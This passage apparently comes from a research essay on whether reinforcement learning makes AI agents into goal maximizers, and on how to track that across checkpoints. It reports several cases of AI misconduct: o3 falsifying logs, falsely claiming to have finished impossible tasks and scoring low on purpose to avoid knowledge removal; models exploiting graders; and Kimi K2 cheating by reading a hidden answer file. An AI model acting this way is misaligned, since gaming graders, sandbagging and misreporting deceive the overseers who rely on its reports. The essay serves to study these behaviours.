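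The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the story. The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review, and would have missed part of the increase if they had counted a fixed list of keywords. The model used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for nearly anything to do with safety or evaluation.

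The released o3 went through safety training after the last of these checkpoints. This probably explains why it scored lower than two earlier checkpoints on a related test, but safety training didn't reduce metagaming everywhere:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a false claim to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
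| Scoring low on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of attempts in the log test, but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the test for scoring low on purpose. In the log test, the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these explanations apart. When it gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, their reasoning about the reward process increased again.

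OpenAI has also seen metagaming increase in more recent runs. A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog cites reports that training checkpoints of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, reason about graders without special prompting. So metagaming isn't limited to o3, but nobody has repeated any of these runs from the same starting point to see how much the increase varies.

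### Representations of the grader inside the network

A model can take its grader into account without writing about it. To look for this, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders for its system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a network's activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description, which trains the first model to write informative descriptions.

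The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript, described the activations at each, and had a Claude model judge the descriptions for awareness of a grader. They counted awareness as nominal if the model being studied only registered that a grader existed, and as exploitative if it considered how the grader would interpret its actions. Because the descriptions can be wrong, the researchers also built probes from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the assistant was writing code, and the other added that it was in training or that someone would grade the code. The probes gave higher readings on the transcripts that the Claude model had flagged from the descriptions.

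Both kinds of awareness increased across snapshots from the training run, but nominal awareness increased more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also flagged more episodes over time, but far fewer than were flagged using the descriptions. The increases came mainly from environments that Anthropic considered at high risk of "grader hacking", in which a model exploits another model that scores it. Digital Applied (2026), in a summary of the system card, reports hidden awareness in about 24% of training episodes in those environments and exploitative awareness in 6%.

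When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it was following the user's instructions. It also earned less of the training reward for its behavior. That reward fell most when they suppressed the most specific of the three directions, which represents using a style that exploits a judging model.

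This is better evidence than the rising curves alone, because it shows the representations help the model earn reward. The representations aren't the only cause of these habits, though. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and reward fell, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to training on outcomes alone, because Anthropic associates the awareness with environments where a model judges the agent's behavior. If a company scaled up training on unit tests instead, awareness might grow much less. The snapshots came from a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the released one in important ways, so Anthropic isn't confident that the released model developed the same way.

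Anthropic notes that strengthening the representations, rather than weakening them, would directly test whether awareness of graders leads to cheating. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a similar experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing the model's activations toward the idea of automated grading affected its reward hacking, falsehoods and violent actions. The researchers interpret this as evidence that a model can have an aligned persona in alignment tests and a reward-hacking one in settings that resemble its training. That would be evidence against the model pursuing a single goal across settings. But they tested only one finished model, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning produced the two personas.

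### Grid-world agents that develop in stages

Researchers can observe a small agent's whole training run and repeat it with little compute. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the other episodes. The mouse received more reward for reaching the cheese sooner.

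Typical runs went through three stages:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way.
3. It took a shortest path to the cheese.

Each stage lasted a long time, and the changes between stages were fairly sudden. At each change, regret (the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could earn) fell sharply and complexity rose. The measure of complexity was the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more settings of the network's parameters perform about equally well. Across 25 runs, it averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

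The theory behind the experiment describes an idealized learner that prefers policies with a low value of

F = nG + λ ln n,

where n is the number of attempts seen so far, G is regret and λ is complexity. Regret is multiplied by n and complexity only by its logarithm, so the learner tolerates more complexity as experience accumulates. Suppose one policy has a regret of 0.3 and a complexity of 28, and another has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 126. After 1,000 attempts, F is 493 for the simple policy and 970 for the complex one, so the learner prefers the simple one. After 10,000 attempts, the values are 3,258 and 2,160, and the preference has reversed. The switch comes at about 4,100 attempts.

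Nobody has worked out exactly how this learner relates to ordinary training, but the predictions drawn from it, sudden drops in regret and rising complexity, held up in the grid. This is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a few checkpoints. A researcher who stopped the run in the second stage would have found a mouse that seemed to be pursuing the corner, and could not have predicted the third stage by extending a smooth curve.

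The third policy is the easiest to describe as pursuing a goal ("get to the cheese"), but it was the most complex by this measure. In the grid, the preference for simplicity therefore delayed goal-directed behavior. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the same preference could favor goal-directed behavior in an agent with many varied environments. A policy of acquiring resources everywhere might be simpler than a separate policy for each environment, so training could settle on it even if it earned less.

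The stages also depended on the settings and the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. The researchers trained 14 or 15 seeds in each of 12 settings, varying the discount factor and how often the cheese was in the corner. Every run skipped the second stage in two settings, and only some runs skipped it in a third. A higher discount factor delayed the second stage, presumably because detours then reduce the reward less. A ten-step detour reduces the reward by 26% when the factor is 0.97, but by only 10% when it is 0.99.

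Behavior can also stay the same while the network changes. In a follow-up study, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured how each part of the network responded when particular starting positions became more common. During the last stage, the network kept reorganizing and becoming simpler although the policy was essentially fixed. Measurements at the end of training also showed traces of when the earlier changes had happened. So two agents that behave alike at one checkpoint may differ internally and could respond differently to further training.

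### Sixty runs from one model

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives a more dramatic example of differences between seeds. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. In 30 runs, Zhong told the model when asking for the score that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other 30, Zhong only asked for the score.

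Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but no two ended up quite alike. Some models claimed humanlike feelings, others became Party loyalists, and others produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. One learned to state that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, while the identities given by trained models included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

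Zhong found the trained models largely self-consistent across questions. A model can therefore become consistent in a direction that depends heavily on chance. Zhong also found that many of the models answered yes to almost any question. A researcher who didn't check for this might have mistaken their claims to be conscious for a specific effect of the training.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and it probably exaggerates how much ordinary runs differ from one another. When a model sets its own reward, an early accident can change how all its later behavior is rewarded, whereas unit tests stay the same whatever the model comes to prefer. But unit tests don't constrain behavior that doesn't affect the score, so a model's goals could also vary between seeds if several goals earned equal reward.

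A trend in one run therefore needs confirmation from other seeds, however many attempts the researchers sampled at each checkpoint. Suppose a measure changed by +18, +3, +11, –4 and +7 percentage points across five training seeds. The average is +7, but a standard 95% interval runs from about –3 to +17. Someone who trained only the first seed would have reported a large increase. Changing the model and recipe adds further uncertainty; vigji looked in Olmo 3 for o3's trend toward its grader and did not find it.

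### How to track a run

These studies suggest a protocol for testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens goal pursuit:

1. Choose a fixed set of measures before training. It should include a formula for directedness at a named goal, the bias and variance of failures, the consistency of preferences, persistence under pressure, trades that pay off after the episode, and the grader's influence on unrelated tasks. Report each one separately, because they can move in different directions.
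2. Give every checkpoint the same tasks, prompts, tools and token limits, and keep those tasks out of training. Save checkpoints often enough to catch sudden changes. Treat safety training as a separate stage, since adding the released o3 to the end of the metagaming curve would hide the rise in some tests.
3. Control for ability and length. Compare attempts that reached the same stage of a task, retest the subtasks at each checkpoint, and report mentions of graders per 1,000 tokens as well as per attempt.
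4. Measure awareness of being tested in several ways. When Anthropic compared internal descriptions, probes and follow-up questions on the same transcripts, they agreed only weakly. Experiments that suppress this awareness also need control directions with no relevant meaning, because altering a network's activations can change its behavior whatever the direction represents.
5. Read transcripts from every checkpoint. If the model's vocabulary has changed, update the scoring rules and apply them to all the checkpoints again.
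6. Train several seeds, and change only one quantity at a time. For example, one group of runs could have more environments with the same compute, and another more compute with the same environments.
7. Record a prediction in advance, including the size of the change and the result that would count against it.

A suitable prediction might be that the share of its ability that a model uses will rise by at least 0.1 between two named checkpoints in all five seeds. A measure that was equally likely to rise or fall would rise in all five seeds only 1 time in 32. But if researchers tracked 20 such measures, all unrelated, and chose afterward which to report, they would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that rose in every seed.

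If such a trend did appear, Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition could help identify which training pressures caused it.

Repeating a leading company's largest run five times would be extremely expensive. It would be cheaper to copy one checkpoint and continue training each copy with a different seed. This would show how much chance affects the later part of a run, but not the early part, because the copies would share everything that happened before the split. To study the early part, researchers would have to repeat complete runs of smaller models.

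## Observations that would separate a maximizer from a set of heuristics

An agent that plans its way to a goal and an agent that follows good heuristics can behave identically on ordinary tasks. To decide between the maximizer and heuristic-policy accounts, we need situations in which the agent's behavior is inconsistent with one of them.

If the maximizer account is right, a goal we name in advance should still predict the agent's behavior after its surroundings change. The agent shouldn't pursue something that used to accompany the goal but clearly no longer does, or repeat a method it knows has stopped working. If the heuristic-policy account is right, the agent shouldn't reliably find suitable new means to the same goal in situations that have little in common with its training. A few such successes would be weak evidence against this account, because heuristics sometimes work outside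 the setting that produced them.

These predictions hold only if the agent knows about the change and is able to respond, which researchers have to check separately. With those checks in place, five changes are useful:

| Change | Maximizer account predicts | Heuristic-policy account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Move the goal away from its usual cues | The agent follows the goal | The agent follows the cues |
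| Block the usual means | It finds another means, even an unfamiliar one | It retries, stops, or does whatever the obstacle triggers |
| Change the price of success | Its effort changes when the costs and benefits do | It makes its usual effort |
| Offer a trade between two tasks | It trades at the rate the goal implies | It follows a local rule, such as finishing the first task first |
| Change a belief about what leads to the goal | Its behavior changes wherever the belief matters | Its behavior changes only where training linked such facts to an action |

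### Moving the goal: the coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. The agent had to avoid enemies and obstacles in randomly generated levels, and in training a wall always stood just beyond the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

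How often an agent reaches a goal can overstate how much it pursues that goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, which could suggest that it was pursuing the coin to some degree. But a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.5% of levels, because the coin often lay in its path. The 3.6-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

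The agent might also have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept running right. The training method also used a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, which is some evidence against the idea that training installs a single goal. The methods now common for language models often have no critic, so this split may not occur in them.

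The experiment ruled out the coin as the agent's target, and it ruled out simple incompetence because the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully. It didn't determine whether the agent was planning a route to the right or had a habit of moving right whenever it could. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimization process.

They also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path better fits the pursuit of some goal or an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness both to a policy that went to the goal's old location and to one that found the new location. The test can therefore detect competent pursuit of the wrong target, but it can't identify how the policy produces its behavior.

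The most useful result for the question of scale is that variety in training helped when it separated the goal from its usual cue. The game generated a new layout for every level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level. In a maze with cheese near one corner, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large. A company could therefore add thousands of environments without weakening a habit if the cue and the goal still coincide in all of them.

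Arghal and colleagues tested a language-model agent in mazes and found that it coped well when the goal moved. Because the goal was given in the prompt each time, this is good evidence that the agent can follow a stated goal in a new layout. It is hardly any evidence that the agent has a goal of its own that persists across tasks.

### Blocked means, prices and trades

Suppose a coding agent usually downloads missing libraries, and we cut off its internet access. An agent with a fixed habit will retry the download or give up, while one that is planning to finish the program might write the two functions it needs. But a general habit of trying something else after a failure could produce the same result. To distinguish planning from this habit, we can add a tempting alternative that doesn't help, such as a library with a similar name that lacks those functions. An agent that checks whether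 each option would help should ignore that library once it has read the description. The maze agent showed mixed behavior of this kind. It fetched a key when a door was locked but was still drawn to keys when there was no door.

The test must leave the agent at least one way to reach the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that when a mouse can't reach any cheese, wandering at random fits the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behavior does. Unless we exclude such cases, any agent counts as pursuing every goal it can't influence.

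Changing the rewards and penalties in a task tests whether an agent weighs them against each other. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for running a slow check that has a 10% chance of catching a serious error. The check is worth running if the penalty for the error is more than 10 points. An agent that maximizes points should start running the check when the penalty passes about 10 points, whether it is checking a program or a contract. An agent with a habit of checking code will check the program whatever the penalty is, and may never check the contract. Letting the agent discover the penalties is a better test than stating them in the prompt, because models can learn a procedure for acting on stated penalties without having priorities of their own.

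An experiment by Langosco and colleagues works as such a test. Their agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although the delay would have lowered its return under discounting. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. A planner whose goal was to open chests would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough. The result fits either a habit of collecting keys or a planner whose goal is keys, so it is stronger evidence that the agent lacked the intended goal than that it wasn't planning.

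The most direct test of whether an agent pursues one goal across several tasks is to make it trade them off against each other. Suppose an agent has an hour to divide between repairing a program and drafting a report, and different graders will score them. If another ten minutes would add 2 points to the program's score and 5 to the report's, an agent that wants the highest total should spend them on the report. An agent with a separate habit for each task might split the hour evenly or do the tasks in the order listed.

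The rates should also agree with each other. If the agent will give up 2 points on task A for 1 on task B, and 3 on B for 1 on C, it should give up about 6 on A for 1 on C, at least for small trades. Someone with several unrelated projects can pass this check too, so the rates also have to match the ones we would predict from the goal we named in advance. If that goal is the total score, for example, every rate should be 1 to 1.

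### Why o3 underperformed

In the belief-change experiments, o3 responded to new facts about its grader, at least in coding. Another dispute about o3, in 2026, shows how much the conclusions depend on the controls.

The test gives a model arithmetic questions that it can easily answer, along with a file describing a policy under which developers won't deploy a model that scores above 50% and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. It may have been trying to avoid those consequences, or it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. According to the prompt, the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and under the policy it needed a low score to be deployed. A helpful model might have concluded that the user wanted it to fail.

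One group of researchers tried to remove this confusion in two ways. In one, they deleted the sentence about deployment, added neutral details to the file and marked the policy as a note for developers only. In the other, they moved the policy into a change log, with a note that it still applied but that the model shouldn't see it. The deliberate errors largely disappeared in both cases, which seemed to favor the second explanation.

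A researcher who had worked on earlier versions of the test objected that some set of edits can probably make almost any misbehavior disappear. The first group accepted that its note for developers might have worked as an instruction to ignore the policy. The earlier tests had used a different control, which kept the policy but changed the consequence of a high score. o3 didn't underperform when that consequence was an updated spreadsheet, lost points or a change in European regulation. The first group replied that the prompt in those tests still mentioned deployment, so only a consequence about deployment could have made the prompt seem inconsistent.

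The researcher then produced results for prompts that didn't mention deployment:

| | High score prevents deployment and removes knowledge | High score has an unrelated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mentions deployment | o3 underperforms | No significant effect |
| Prompt doesn't mention deployment | o3 underperforms (by 10.6 percentage points with a minimal prompt) | No significant effect |

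o3 underperformed even when the prompt left out deployment, which shouldn't have happened if the mixed message were the whole explanation. The first group agreed that this answered its objection. These controls were decisive because they changed one suspected cause at a time, whereas the earlier edits had changed several. But they show only that confusion doesn't explain all of the underperformance. The two groups, which had used somewhat different files, still disagreed about how much of it was due to confusion.

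The result is evidence that o3 wasn't just scoring low whenever a file mentioned a threshold. It doesn't show that o3 had a general goal of being deployed, because a learned aversion to passages about losing knowledge or being replaced would produce the same result. Before its safety training, o3 showed no consistent pattern in when it underperformed, which we would not expect if its capabilities training had already given it a steady goal of this kind.

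*Model Incrimination* argues that a worrying action doesn't establish a bad motive, since confusion can cause the same action. It provides six environments where researchers can practice generating and testing explanations. On its alignment blog, Anthropic describes a stricter way to score explanations. Language models write explanations of a model's behavior, but Anthropic doesn't treat even compelling ones as true. It tests only predictions about whether a particular edit to the prompt will change the behavior, and the effect of each edit can be measured. The same standard would suit claims about maximizers, because they are easy to make persuasive after the fact.

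### Planning inside agents trained without a planner

An agent must plan to fit the maximizer account, but observers often can't tell from its behavior whether it does. Researchers have therefore looked for plans inside agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning, in which designers give the agent neither a model of its environment nor a procedure for searching through possible moves.

The strongest evidence comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. They would call the agent a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

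Researchers used simple probes to read from a box-pushing agent's activations which squares it would enter and which way it would push each box. The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent appeared to drop routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

The researchers then changed the plans. They designed levels where the agent could take a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They altered its activations to mark the short route as one it wouldn't use and to point it toward the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they made random changes of similar size. The same method sent a box the long way round 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1%. These results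 show that the decoded plans helped cause the agent's behavior, and they are much better evidence than probing alone provides.

Bush and colleagues also examined checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training and found that the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its plans were easy to decode. More reinforcement learning can therefore turn an agent that doesn't plan into one that does. But they found this mainly in Sokoban, with some evidence from a version of Pac-Man, and they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

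In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the trained Sokoban agent to a team of AI research agents without telling them what the first study had found. On average, the team recovered 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings, or 75.8%. It recovered the probing results more readily than the causal ones and missed the two-way search. This is a partial check on the original analysis, not a replication, because the research agents examined the same trained network and Chung worked on both studies. The underlying models might also have read the 2025 paper during pretraining, although another research system using the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

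An agent may also learn to plan when it could get by without planning. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained to survive in a simulated world of 96 × 96 squares by finding food and water, sleeping, and avoiding predators. They could see only a small part of this world at a time. In a 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan report that they could predict an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal state. The agents also chose which food patches to revisit based on several factors, including how recently they had visited and how much food they had found.

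This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban result. An agent with regular habits could have a predictable future position without planning, just as a train does because it follows a track. The agents were also trained to track their current position, which probably made positions easier to decode. A better test would be to change the decoded destination and watch where the agent goes.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) describes a contrary case. Nagar and Tan used group relative policy optimization to train small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to choose tic-tac-toe moves. The trained models picked the best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the original models when forced to use the same answer format.

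Training mainly made the stage of the game more prominent in the best model's internal representations, and the stage can be found by counting the marks on the board. Probes were no better at detecting strategic facts, such as whether the player had to block, after training than before. Replacing the written description of the board with a drawn grid cut one model's accuracy from 73% to 44%. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only a little more than half the time.

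All this fits the heuristic-policy account well, but Nagar and Tan read the activations at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any planning the model did while writing out its reasoning. Each episode also rewarded a single move, so the models never had to carry out a plan. In Sokoban, a careless early push could make the puzzle unsolvable. Perhaps reinforcement learning produces planning mainly on tasks where failing to look ahead lowers the reward, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this.

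Even clear evidence that an agent plans doesn't show that it pursues the same goal across different tasks. The Sokoban agent has one goal because it has one task. Arghal and colleagues decoded an agent's next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing, but the prompt had given the agent its goal. An agent could use the same planning ability to pursue many unrelated goals.

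### How much one result should count

Suppose we think the odds are 1 to 4 that an agent is a maximizer and not a set of heuristics, which is a probability of 20%. We block its usual means, and it finds an unfamiliar one. We had judged this result to have a probability of 0.8 on the maximizer account and 0.3 on the heuristic-policy account. To update the odds, we multiply each side by the probability of the result:

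(1 × 0.8) : (4 × 0.3) = 0.8 : 1.2 = 2 : 3.

The probability that the agent is a maximizer has risen from 20% to 40%. If the agent had failed, the odds would have been (1 × 0.2) : (4 × 0.7), or 1 to 14, and the probability would have fallen to about 7%.

If an agent passes ten such tests, the evidence favors the maximizer account by (0.8 / 0.3)^10, or about 18,000 to 1, provided that, on each account, passing one test doesn't change the probability of passing the next. Ten versions of the same locked-door puzzle don't meet this condition, because one habit of looking for keys could solve them all.

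In the extreme case, an agent that passes one version is certain to pass the other nine. The last nine results then add nothing, and the odds stay at 2 to 3. In a less extreme case, an agent that has passed every version so far might have a 98% chance of passing the next on the maximizer account and a 95% chance on the heuristic-policy account. The ten results together then favor the maximizer account by

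(0.8 / 0.3) × (0.98 / 0.95)^9 = 3.5.

The odds become 3.5 to 4, so nine further tests have raised the probability only from 40% to about 47%. Running one test of each of the five kinds, on tasks that have little in common, would be more informative.

An agent with more training has more habits, so it is more likely to pass a test without having a general goal. If the chance that a set of heuristics passes rises from 0.3 to 0.7, passing the same test raises the probability that the agent is a maximizer only from 20% to 22%. Anyone comparing checkpoints therefore needs tests that remain unfamiliar to the later ones. Otherwise, a rising pass rate may only reflect more habits.

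### Accounts in between

The maximizer and heuristics accounts don't cover every possibility. An agent might pursue one goal by planning, but only in settings that resemble its training. It would then pass many of the tests for a maximizer in coding tasks with visible scoring, but fail them in ordinary conversation.

Suppose we divide the initial 80% for heuristics equally between a training-only goal and pure habits, giving each 40% and leaving 20% for a maximizer. The agent then passes a test in a coding task, which has a probability of 0.8 if it is a maximizer or has a training-only goal, and 0.3 if it has only habits. The probabilities become 27% for a maximizer, 53% for a training-only goal and 20% for pure habits. Passing makes a maximizer somewhat more likely, but it can't distinguish one from an agent with a training-only goal, because both were equally likely to pass.

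Next we run a similar test outside coding, in a conversation about gardening, and the agent fails. If the probability of failing is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 under the three accounts, the probability that the agent is a maximizer drops to 8% and the probability that it has a training-only goal rises to 69%, so this is the test that separates those two accounts.

We could also find out which feature of training activates the goal by giving the agent a coding task with visible tests, a coding task without them, a medical task with a visible scoring sheet, and a medical task without one. If the goal appears whenever scoring is visible, the cue is probably scoring. If it appears in both coding tasks and neither medical task, the cue is probably coding.

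An agent's goal might also depend on how an attempt begins. In one experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using clues that were wrong 30% of the time, but the program that gave the clues also revealed which file contained the number. The model cheated by reading the file in about 77% of attempts. When researchers had it continue from two different opening paragraphs written in its own style, it cheated in 65% of attempts from one and 38% from the other. An average over attempts would suggest a moderate tendency to cheat and hide the part of the variation that depends on the model's initial line of thought. An agent like this could pursue one goal skillfully throughout an attempt and a different one in the next.

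Finally, an agent could have a general goal and keep some habits from training, like the attraction to useless keys. A single odd action therefore doesn't refute the maximizer account. Such actions are evidence against it if they remain common even when they set back the agent's goal and the agent has information showing that they don't help.

### What a trend with scale would look like

The results below count as evidence only if they come from controlled comparisons of checkpoints, using tests that have already detected the goal in a model trained to pursue it.

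These results would confirm a trend toward maximizer-like behavior:

- When the goal and its usual cues separate, later checkpoints follow the goal more often, including in kinds of task that were absent from training.
- When the usual means stops working, later checkpoints more often find one that training never rewarded, and they ignore tempting alternatives that lead nowhere.
- The rates at which an agent trades success on one task for success on another move closer to the rates that the named goal implies.
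- A new belief about what leads to the goal comes to affect medical advice, stories and conversation about as much as it affects code.
- Changing one internal representation of the goal redirects the agent's plans in several unrelated tasks, and does so more reliably at later checkpoints.
- These changes appear together across training seeds, and they become larger when researchers add varied environments without adding compute.

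If longer episodes made agents accept longer delays in pursuit of the same goal, that would strengthen the case that they are maximizers. An agent that didn't accept longer delays could still be a maximizer, because its goal could end with the episode.

These results would refute such a trend, at least over the range of training that researchers tested:

- Later checkpoints succeed more often on familiar tasks but follow misleading cues just as often as earlier ones, even when they know where the goal is.
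- Later checkpoints become more sensitive to prices and beliefs in settings that resemble training, while their behavior elsewhere stays the same.
- Predicting the agent's behavior requires a different goal for each kind of task, and no single goal predicts it better as training continues.
- Planning improves, but the prompt or the opening of an attempt determines what the agent plans for, and trades between tasks show no common goal.
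- The apparent trend disappears when researchers compare checkpoints on tasks they are equally able to do, or it changes direction from one training seed to another.
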